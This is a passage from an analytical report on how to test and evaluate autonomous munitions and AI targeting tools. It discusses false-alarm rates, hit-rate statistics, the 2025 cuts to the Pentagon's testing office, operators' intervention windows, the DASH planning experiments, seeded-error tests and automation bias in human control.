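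Captive flights are especially good for measuring false alarms. The 95% precision threshold requires a false-alarm rate of one in 200 for the quiet box and one in 2,000 for the busy one. Demonstrating those rates takes 598 different vehicles for the quiet box and 5,990 for the busy one, with no false alarms. Ordinary roads can supply that many vehicles, unlike a test range. If an aircraft carries the unarmed sensor over farmland where there are no air-defence radars, every target the sensor declares is a false alarm.

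Live shots are still necessary because a captive flight leaves out the launch, the dive, the last-second corrections and the fuse. Testers can use fewer live shots than captive flights to check that the munition hits the object it declared and that its software behaves as it did in captive flight. Simulation can cover rare or dangerous combinations, provided it has first predicted the results of real flights. Adding 100,000 simulated attacks to 60 live ones and reporting 100,060 trials would be misleading, since the simulated attacks all share the simulator's errors.

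The American AARGM-ER, an air-launched missile that homes in on enemy radars, shows how these kinds of trial affect one another. In 2022, DOT&E advised the Navy to consider more captive flights before live firings, to find faults early and gather data for checking simulations. According to DOT&E, problems in testing in the 2024 financial year led to software changes that stopped further live firings, and the Navy began an unplanned series of captive flights. In the 2025 financial year, only one of three tests against simulated air defences succeeded, according to FlightGlobal.

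DOT&E then recommended more captive flights before live shots resumed. It also reported that the Navy had made limited progress validating its simulations, partly because the troubled tests had yielded little or no data. Failed live shots can therefore make it harder to validate simulations meant to reduce the need for such shots.

One success in three tests is weak evidence of the missile's true success rate, which could be anywhere from about 1% to 91% at 95% confidence. The two failures were still useful because engineers could look for their causes. The Navy later reported a successful live shot without GPS, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026), but the total number of tests is unclear. If the software has changed since the earlier tests, we can't simply add that success to their results. FlightGlobal also reports that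 DOT&E doesn't expect the missile's formal operational test until after the Navy declares initial operational capability. Crews may therefore have the missile before the test meant to show whether it works in realistic conditions.

### What a 75% hit rate leaves out

Manufacturers often offer a single percentage instead of this kind of record. Trimble (2026) reports in *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that Shield AI's claim of 75% or more came from the company's own data on its Hivemind software in recent conflicts, including the war in Ukraine. The figure may well be accurate, but an evaluator needs to know four more things before using it.

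A weapon's hit rate depends on whether hits are divided by attacks or by launches. Suppose a force launches 100 munitions. The enemy brings down 20 on the way, 12 find no target, and 68 attack, of which 51 hit. The hit rate is 75% of attacks but only 51% of launches. The estimate also becomes more precise with more attacks. Nine hits in 12 attacks is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. With 300 hits in 400 attacks, the range narrows to about 70% to 79%.

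The company's comparison with GPS-guided munitions is fair only if both kinds of weapon faced similar targets, weather and jamming. Crews might have saved the autonomous weapons for exposed vehicles on clear days. The figure was also for "the best autonomous weapons", so a buyer of an ordinary one should expect worse performance.

A hit rate doesn't reflect what the misses hit, just as it doesn't reflect the cost of a correct hit. The percentage is the same whether the 17 misses in the example landed in empty fields or hit family cars. It also can't be turned into a wrong-target rate, because it doesn't distinguish between a munition that aimed at the right vehicle and missed, and one that aimed at the wrong vehicle and hit it.

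A company that counts its own results can select which flights to include, and crews may report a kill when they see only smoke. Trimble's article describes the figure both as a rate of striking targets and as a probability of kill, although a munition can strike an armoured vehicle without destroying it. Jamming makes counting even harder, because no video comes back when the link is down. The flights that depend most on autonomy may therefore have the least evidence of what happened.

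An evaluator should ask for a record of every launch, including the software version, the conditions, what the munition classified the target as, what it hit, and the evidence for that hit. If the company has no record for a quarter of the launches, the evaluator should list that quarter as "unknown" in the main results and not count it as hits.

### Who should run the trials

A weapon's developer tests it first. The developer's engineers know the software and can fix a fault the same day, but the company benefits if the weapon passes. The armed service that wants the weapon then runs its own trials. It has the ranges, aircraft and crews, and it knows how soldiers would use the weapon, but it may have spent years defending the programme's budget. An independent tester has less at stake in the result, though it usually depends on the developer and the service for data.

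In the United States, the independent tester is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It sets policy, approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results, while the services run most of the trials. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York air-defence gun.

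The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives guidance for weapons like the invented munition. Developers train and tune their software on some data and share a further test set with the testers, so that both can reproduce the same results. The manual's most important rule is that testers must also keep an independent set that the developers never see, containing none of the training, tuning or shared test data. This set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time. Without it, engineers could keep adjusting the software until it passed on the pictures they had, perhaps without realising that it had improved at nothing else.

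The manual also gives testers access to the training data and the trained models, so they can check for overlap. Under the manual, testers should also consider how shrinking a network to fit a smaller computer affects it, which could matter a great deal for a munition. The manual lists combinatorial testing, the family of methods that includes the plan based on pairs, and calls for simulation of rare and dangerous conditions.

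The manual doesn't set a number of trials. It leaves test teams to define what counts as adequate, for example by measuring how much the test data differ from the training data. It also doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. If the developer used reinforcement learning to train the munition to search the box, the manual would cover its recognition software but not its search software.

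Independence makes some kinds of testing harder. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a 2024 paper on combining different kinds of test, argues that many methods from AI research are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because one organisation develops a system and another tests it. DOT&E now wants to merge much of the testing by contractors, developers and operational testers, which would reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix. But a tester who has helped to shape a munition for three years may be reluctant to fail it. A sensible compromise is to share data from the beginning, but have people who had no part in the development keep the independent data and run the final trials.

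### The American test office since the 2025 cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 82 civilians before the cut and was authorised to have 126. Hegseth called some of its work redundant and non-essential in his memo, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

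A reasonable argument for the cuts was that the services have their own test teams, and a second layer of review can delay a weapon that troops need. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025).

A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programmes on the testing office's oversight list had fallen from 265 to 173, partly because of staff shortages. Authorised civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were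 now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Much of the evidence of greater risk comes from staff who lost colleagues, and it does not prove that any particular faulty weapon got through.

New autonomous weapons could be among the least supervised. By February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route to the field, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing whichever route a programme takes, but with fewer staff outside the services, there are fewer people to notice if a service interprets "realistic" loosely.

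On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, also restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. That danger is real, since an enemy would want to know that a missile fails against a certain kind of jamming. But the reports also let legislators and the public learn about failures such as those of the AARGM-ER. POGO, a campaign group, has republished the reports. Senator Warren's office argues that federal law requires an unclassified version with no restrictions on distribution.

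### Combat as evidence

Combat can reveal things about a weapon that no test range can, because the enemy's jammers operate at full power, its crews try to survive, and nobody has cleared the roads beforehand. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of its systems in recent conflicts was "highly valuable" because it helped the agency assess performance, improve software and identify features to add to its tests. A commander may also argue that waiting for 2,995 error-free attacks would leave troops exposed to radars and missiles that an imperfect munition could destroy now.

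But combat is a poor place to measure a wrong-target rate. If a force used its first 299 attacks in war as the trial and the true rate was 5%, it would attack about 15 wrong objects in the course of measuring it. Some of those objects might have people in them, who have not agreed to take part in a test. A commander would also struggle to show that the force had met its duty to verify targets if it could have tested the munition's recognition software on a range and didn't.

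Combat data are also often worse than trial data. Nobody controls the conditions, the munition destroys itself, and investigators may never reach the site. Access can be a problem even within one government. Patriot air-defence systems have helped to defend Ukraine, but DOT&E reported that it didn't have access to the US Army's data on their performance. Fixes made in response to combat also need their own trials, as DOT&E says of software and hardware updates to THAAD, an American missile-defence system that took part in the defence of Israel.

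Combat evidence is therefore most useful for finding faults in a weapon that has already passed its trials, and for making the next trials more realistic. A force can also collect some of it without letting the munition choose a target. Crews could carry the invented munition's sensor on reconnaissance drones over the front, record what the software would have attacked, and compare its choices with later imagery. They could then count false alarms without attacking anything, but they would still need live shots on a range to test the dive.

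## Measuring decision speed and the time left for a human

Testers should time each of a munition's attacks as well as count the right and wrong ones. "Speed" can mean three things, and a manufacturer who improves one of them may leave the operator with less time.

*Computing time* is how long the machine takes to turn sensor data into an answer, such as "radar vehicle, 96% confidence". *Decision speed* is the time from first detection to commitment, which includes computing time, radio delays, any human review and often considerable flight time. The *intervention window* is the part of that time in which a human can still understand what the weapon is about to do and stop it.

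In the clinic example, the munition committed to its attack three seconds after detection. Suppose its designers now let the operator cancel an attack during the approach.

### The intervention window of one munition

The munition detects a vehicle at 2,000 m and closes at an average of 50 m/s. The operator can abort the attack until the munition is 300 m from the vehicle. On a 30-degree dive, it is then at a height of 150 m, and any lower it can't pull out. The munition covers the 1,700 m between detection and this point in 34 seconds, which is its decision speed.

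The operator doesn't get all of that time. The software needs 3 seconds to classify the vehicle and raise an alert. The radio link takes 2 seconds in total to carry the picture to the operator and the abort command back. The operator has been watching something else and takes 5 seconds to turn to the alert. That leaves 24 seconds to study the picture, check the map for a clinic, decide, and press a button.

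These seconds matter a great deal. Richard and colleagues reviewed research on people who supervise remote vehicles or several machines at once, and found that the time available was consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well they took over. It often mattered more than experience. (How well a particular crew uses its 24 seconds is a question for trials of the crew.)

The table shows what happens to the window when one thing changes and the 10 seconds of delays otherwise stay the same.

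| Change | From detection to last abort | Left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 s | 24 s |
| Software takes 1 second instead of 3 | 34 s | 26 s |
| Munition closes at 100 m/s | 17 s | 7 s |
| Sensor detects the vehicle at 3,000 m | 54 s | 44 s |
| Haze delays detection until 1,000 m | 14 s | 4 s |
| Munition circles for 60 seconds before attacking | 94 s | 84 s |

Faster software leaves the operator slightly more time if the designers don't use the saved time for something else. Flying the munition toward its target faster improves decision speed but leaves the operator less time. Doubling the closing speed removes more than two thirds of the operator's time, because radio delay and human reaction time stay the same. Making the munition slower to attack adds the most time, but the radar may drive away before the attack.

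One operator may also have to supervise several munitions. If six of them raise alerts at once, the operator has 4 seconds for each, and only if switching between alerts takes no time. If each of the five switches takes 2 seconds, 14 of the 24 seconds remain, or little more than 2 per alert.

The munition's default determines what happens to alerts the operator doesn't reach. Suppose the operator needs 12 seconds to judge a picture properly and so reviews only two of the six. If the munitions attack unless told to stop, the other four attack without anyone having looked at their pictures. If they need approval, those four break off, and the force loses some targets but keeps control. Two designs with the same 24-second window can carry very different risks, so an evaluator should report the default along with the length of the window.

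If the enemy jams the link, an operator has no time to intervene, however long the approach lasts, and the munition's operating envelope allows for jamming throughout the flight. Some weapons may be designed to give an operator no chance to intervene after launch. The Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack apparently had no antenna for communicating with an operator, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. If so, any human control over that attack had to come before launch.

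To measure the window, testers need synchronised clocks to record the times of the first detection, the alert on the operator's screen, the operator's response, the arrival of the abort command, and the last moment the command would have worked. They should report the worst cases as well as the average. A link that usually takes 2 seconds might take 15 on one flight in 20, leaving the operator 11 seconds.

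### A thousand targets in a day

Armies also measure speed by how many targets they strike in a given time. On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, a campaign of air and missile strikes on Iran. US Central Command statements in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) put the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

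A tempo of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to check each target also depends on how many teams share the work. If 100 teams each spend 12 hours reviewing targets, they have 1,200 hours in total, or 72 minutes per target. Only a single team working around the clock would be limited to 86 seconds per target.

Staff can also do the work in advance. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the operation followed months of planning against these targets, and in some cases years. The briefing transcript, the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, also has him saying that strikes from across the region had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

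The counts vary. The Jerusalem Post (2026) gives 900 targets for the first day, 1,200 by the end of the second and 1,700 by the end of the third. On those figures, the average interval between targets grew from 96 seconds on the first day to nearly five minutes on the second, then fell to about three. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or one about every four minutes. A slower pace doesn't necessarily mean more careful checks, because planners had probably found many of the later targets only recently and done less preparation on them.

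When a strike is prepared long in advance, the information behind it can go out of date, as it had before the Minab school strike on the first day of the war. According to Klare, it is unclear whether AI played a part, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Preventing that strike required another look at the site before launch rather than more time in the missile's final seconds.

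An investigator can't tell from the tempo alone whether humans had enough time. They would also need the working hours spent on each target, the date of its last check, and the share of targets that staff had added within the past day. It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to the tempo. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve the tempo. That is plausible, but the months of planning and the more than 100 aircraft in the first wave could also have contributed a lot.

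### Speed and quality in the DASH experiments

A fast plan that doesn't work can be worse than a slow one, so experiments on speed should also measure quality. The US Air Force has tried to do this in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build planning tools (in about two weeks for DASH 2), and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of human staff. The tools recommend plans to people and don't control weapons.

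The table combines official figures with those in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

| Round | Human staff | AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Baseline | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than humans |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Disputed |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under one minute | 97% of plans viable for the best tool |

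In DASH 2, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes their accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true if the human plans had just as many faults, though Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch.

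The difference between 16 minutes and 8 seconds is a 400-fold difference in speed per plan, but it mostly disappears once somebody has to check the plans. This example assumes that an officer needs 4 minutes to check each plan and that 70% of plans are valid, whoever writes them. (The 70% figure comes from one of the DASH 2 tools, and a single adjustment would reportedly have raised it above 90%.) The human staff took a little over 5 minutes per plan, so each attempt takes about 9 minutes with the check, and a valid plan takes about 13 minutes on average. With the AI tool, nearly all the time is spent checking, and a valid plan takes about 6 minutes on average. The tool is still useful under these assumptions, but only a bit more than twice as fast.

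Skipping the check is tempting because it would restore the 400-fold advantage. Henley reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer trying to read all of one company's solutions in an hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each.

DASH 3 is the strongest evidence in the series that speed doesn't have to reduce quality. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were viable twice as often as the humans' plans. On these problems, requiring people to write every plan from scratch would have made planning slower and the plans worse.

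These results call for caution, partly because the Air Force both ran and reported the experiment. It also compared the best tool with typical human performance, when a fairer test would have compared the best tool with the best human team, or an average tool with an average team. Staff simulated the weather by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed, although the general's example of an error in DASH 2 involved weather. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and staff might do better than 48% on tasks they practise every week. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the Air Force says the tools were up to 90% faster, but going from 19 minutes to under one would save about 95% of the time.

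A larger follow-on called MASH took place in May 2026. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that early results showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers have also collected data on operators' workload. The most useful single result would be the time from receiving a problem to having a workable plan that a human has checked.

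### Agent Network and Lavender

The Pentagon is already moving such tools out of the laboratory. In June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a system of AI agents. Richard and colleagues describe the agents as continuously scanning intelligence and operational systems and presenting commanders with options. The system aims to provide new target options within seconds, according to Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the planned uses.

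Agent Network isn't an autonomous weapon, because people decide what to do with its recommendations. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". To test that promise, an evaluator would want to measure how many minutes officers have to judge each option. Suppose an officer needs 3 minutes to check an option and so can check 20 an hour. If the agents produce 60 an hour, either 40 unchecked options pile up every hour or the officer spends one minute on each. The department could add two more officers or limit the agents' output. Otherwise, faster computing reduces the time for judgement, even though a human still approves every option.

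Richard and colleagues describe the same problem in an invented scenario. How fast the system produces items, not how many the staff can handle, determines how many each officer has to monitor, so officers have the least time when the fighting is most intense. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network. Those tests should include the busiest hour that planners expect, because testing during a quiet period would show almost nothing about this problem.

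In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. They had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and handling dozens a day. The officers said an internal review had found the software wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

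If the officers' account is right, the 20 seconds reflected a choice more than a physical limit. Sixty such checks take 20 minutes, so an officer could have spent several times as long on each and still finished in a morning. An operator has a fixed number of seconds once a munition is diving, but commanders choose how long officers spend reviewing a name on a list. What the officer checks also matters. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a radar vehicle in a clear picture, but even an hour spent confirming that someone is a man can't reveal that the software has marked the wrong man.

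### Missile defence and control in advance

The strongest argument for speed comes from missile defence. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 km from a ship, flying at 900 metres per second, will arrive in about 28 seconds. If the ship has to launch an interceptor at least 12 seconds before impact, and its radar needs 3 seconds to classify the missile, the crew has about 13 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has 1.3 seconds for each, which is too short for anyone to make a real decision about each shot.

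American air defences faced such attacks in the war with Iran, intercepting hundreds of ballistic missiles in roughly the first 57 hours, according to General Caine in the Department of War transcript.

In such cases, people can exercise control before the attack by deciding which part of the sky the system may fire into, which heights and speeds count as a threat, and when to switch on the automatic mode. Suppose a crew lets the system fire by itself only at objects below 300 metres that are heading for the ship at more than 250 metres per second. Airliners don't normally fly that low and that fast. A drone at 50 metres per second falls outside these limits, but it needs more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, so the crew has time to decide whether to fire at it.

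This kind of control depends on how well the limits are set. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. Tighter criteria, set before the aircraft took off, would have helped, and more time to look at the screen might have helped too.

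Evaluators can test such limits by replaying months of recorded civilian and friendly air traffic through the settings and counting how many aircraft the system would have fired at. They can then fly target missiles close to the limits, some slightly too slow and some slightly too high, and count how many get through. The commander who chooses the settings should see both counts.

The same argument is much harder to make for the loitering munition. Civilian lorries that it could mistake for a radar are common on farm roads, whereas very few civilian objects fly at a ship at 900 metres per second. The munition can also wait, and testers can measure how often a radar crew leaves in the meantime. If circling for 60 seconds lets 5 in 100 radars escape but gives the operator 84 seconds to decide instead of 24, many commanders might accept the loss. They might reasonably refuse if the radar is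 about to guide a missile at their own aircraft.

### Repeated errors and escalation

Speed also multiplies mistakes. The number of times a force repeats an error depends on how often it attacks, how often the error occurs, and how long people take to notice. Suppose a force attacks one target every 86 seconds, the same data fault affects 5% of its targets, and the first reliable damage report takes six hours. By then it has made about 250 attacks, roughly 12 of them on the wrong kind of place. At one attack every half hour, it would have made 12 attacks, with a fair chance that none were wrong.

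Critics of AI targeting worry about this combination of speed and thin review. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Faster software could also help find mistakes. Klare says Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The force can correct an error sooner if the reports are accurate and someone asks why the strike went wrong, but it will quickly repeat the error in more strikes if it uses the software only to choose the next targets.

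A force can limit repeated errors by attacking in stages. It might send two of ten munitions with a new software version, check what they hit, and only then release the other eight. Evaluators should measure how long it takes to discover a wrong attack and stop the next one, because that delay matters as much as the error rate. They can plant a fault in an exercise and count the simulated attacks that occur before someone halts them.

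Fast systems on opposite sides could also provoke each other, even if each one follows its own rules. For example, two navies might both have drones that treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack and respond within two seconds. If one drone switches on its targeting radar to identify a fishing boat, an enemy drone could fire at it, and another drone from the first navy could fire back. The two sides could exchange fire several times within ten seconds, before any officer has finished reading the first alert.

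The evidence that this would happen in a real war is thin. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but that was one game, and its human players were guessing how such systems would behave. A real case comes from financial markets, where automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes on 6 May 2010. American regulators later found that prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one key contract for five seconds.

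Two enemies have no shared authority that can impose a pause on both of them, as an exchange can on its traders. Each side can still build a pause into its own weapons, for instance by requiring a human to approve any second shot at a new opponent, but it would have to accept that the other side might shoot during the pause. Testers can't obtain the enemy's software, so they should run their own against many simulated opponents, including cautious and badly designed ones, and check whether the shooting stops when one side stops.

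## Testing whether the human is in control

A 24-second window helps only if the operator can recognise a wrong attack in that time. Manufacturers say that most of the loitering munitions Bode and Watts studied let the operator watch a strike over a two-way link and call it off. Bode and Watts nevertheless concluded that human control over specific targeting decisions may be "more nominal than meaningful". Public sources contain too little information to judge the quality of that control, and the two researchers want states to publish how they train operators.

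Suppose the invented munition recommends 200 attacks and its operator approves all 200. The operator may have studied every picture and agreed each time, or may have pressed the button without looking, and the log would be the same either way. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to include some attacks the operator should refuse.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A trained crew was operating the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

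About ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two shootings, which killed three people in all, as a cascade of human and machine failures. The automatic tracking and the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones both failed. An automated decision aid made an error, and the established practice was to default to the automatic settings.

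The crew that fired on the Tornado had more than twice as long to decide as the munition's operator would have, but their training discouraged them from using the time. Exercises in which a few friendly aircraft appeared as threats might have exposed this weakness before the war.

### Two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions that a system must meet. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do.

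Having an operator watch the weapon full-time is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the two conditions. Suppose a commander wants a radar destroyed only because it threatens a flight of aircraft, and the aircraft turn back at minute 12. If the munition's link is jammed and it still attacks the radar at minute 20, it has followed its instructions but is no longer responding to the commander's reason for the attack.

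Testers can check tracking with pairs of trials that differ in one fact. In one trial the radar stands beside a clinic, and in the other it stands beside an empty barn. If the commander would attack only beside the barn but the munition attacks in both trials, the munition doesn't respond to the commander's reason for sparing the clinic. The testers then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the barn, and check that the munition's behaviour stays the same. A munition that can't recognise a clinic could still pass if the crew had stored the clinic's location or if the operator stopped the attack, so the test should include the crew.

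Tracing requires the officer named on the form as responsible to understand the weapon. An officer who has never seen the munition fly and can't say what it does when it loses its target can be blamed, but doesn't meet this requirement.

### Four things an evaluator can observe

Later researchers turned the two conditions into four more practical properties. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used these in a study of driving, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. First, people must define the circumstances in which the system may morally operate, and mechanisms must keep it within them. Second, the human and the machine need compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. Third, the human needs the ability and the authority to control the outcome. Fourth, each action must link to a person who knows they are responsible for it.

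The munition's operating envelope and runtime limits cover much of the first property. For the other three, the table lists what to observe about the people who use the munition.

| What to observe | How to test it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The operator predicts what the munition will do | Before each flight, show the operator 20 vehicles and several possible faults, and record what they expect | The predictions are no better than a simple guess |
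| The operator notices when it is wrong | Plant wrong recommendations among right ones | The operator misses many errors, or refuses right and wrong recommendations equally often |
| The operator can stop it in time | Record when each abort command reaches the munition | Commands arrive after the last moment at which they work |
| The crew can identify who is responsible | After each trial, ask everyone separately who could have refused the attack | They name different people, or someone who lacked the information or the authority |

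Prediction scores can overstate how well the operator predicts the munition's behavior. If the munition would attack only 4 of the 20 vehicles, an operator who always answers "no attack" is right 16 times out of 20. The evaluator should report how many of the four attacks the operator predicted, separately from the other 16 answers. Prediction matters most when the enemy jams the operator's link to the munition.

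An operator may also notice an error but fail to stop the attack. Suppose the operator notices 12 of 20 planted errors and sends an abort command in time for 10, but the link delivers only 9 of those commands before the munition is too low to pull out. The operator noticed 60% of the errors but prevented only 45% of the wrong attacks.

Even when everyone is honest, responsibility can be lost because each person assumes someone else has it. The operator may believe the commander accepted the risk when choosing the box, while the commander expects the operator to check each target, and both assume an intelligence officer has updated the list of clinics. Interviewing them separately after a trial would reveal these assumptions, which an officer's signature on the report would hide.

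### A seeded-error test

A seeded-error test measures how often an operator notices a mistake. For example, testers might show an operator 200 recommendations to attack, 20 of them wrong. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

| | Operator rejects | Operator accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right recommendations | 18 | 162 | 180 |

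The operator catches 60% of the errors and refuses 10% of the good recommendations. As with the recognition software, overall accuracy is a poor measure. The operator decides correctly 174 times out of 200, or 87%, but somebody who approved everything without looking would be right 90% of the time.

The catch rate can mislead too, because an operator who rejected 60% of recommendations at random would also catch about 60% of the errors. Psychologists therefore use a measure of sensitivity called d-prime, which compares the two rates:

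d-prime = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good recommendations refused)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. For this operator, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d-prime is about 1.5. An operator who rejects at random has a d-prime of zero. A more suspicious operator with the same d-prime of 1.5 might catch 80% of the errors but reject 24% of the good recommendations. A commander can ask operators to be more suspicious, but raising their d-prime requires better pictures, better training or more time.

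With only twenty errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the evaluator can't tell whether this operator misses most errors or only one in five.

In the busy box with 5 radar vehicles and 500 others, the software declared an average of 4.75 true targets and 5 false ones. At these rates, the operator would refuse 10% of the true targets, leaving 4.275, and accept 40% of the false ones, leaving 2. Wrong targets would fall from about 51% of attacks to 32%. Across the interval for the catch rate, that 32% could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%.

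The operator raises precision, but only to 68%, far below the 95% threshold in the assurance case. The operator would have to catch more than 19 of every 20 errors to reach the threshold while still refusing 10% of the radars. In the quiet box, with 50 other vehicles, the same operator would raise precision from about 90% to just over 95%. Human review is therefore a poor substitute for restricting where the munition may search.

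The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If testers plant pictures of tractors, almost any operator will do well, but a person may make the same mistake as the software when a lorry's mast makes it look like a target. The best source of planted errors is the software's own false alarms from captive flights. Testers should also plant errors that aren't visible in the picture, such as a real radar just outside the box or beside a clinic marked on the map, and report the results for each kind of error separately.

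### Automation bias and its opposite

An operator who misses 40% of the errors may trust the machine too much or may be unable to tell the vehicles apart. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

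Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment that helps separate bias from lack of skill. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The first answer shows how well people do alone, and any change shows how much the advice influenced them. If people defer equally to the analyst and the algorithm, their deference isn't specific to machines.

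How much people relied on the algorithm depended on their background in AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to it. People with a little more relied on it too heavily, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, respondents' general trust in AI, and whether the adviser had a reputation for competence.

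This pattern raises the possibility that a short introductory course makes operators more confident without making them better at spotting errors. The survey can't establish this, because it compared people who already had different backgrounds and included no training. An armed force could check by running the seeded-error test before and after its own course.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave Horowitz and Kahn's experiment to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This suggests that the public may perform the task differently from the relatively junior military staff who would do it in practice, a difference Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect.

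That is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers from a group of 529 and received a little course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes. West Point teaches its students about AI and military decisions, but it also selects them, and the researchers say they can't prove that the training made the difference. The cadets also weren't tired or responsible for a weapon in flight. The result is a good reason to test real crews instead of assuming that they behave like the public.

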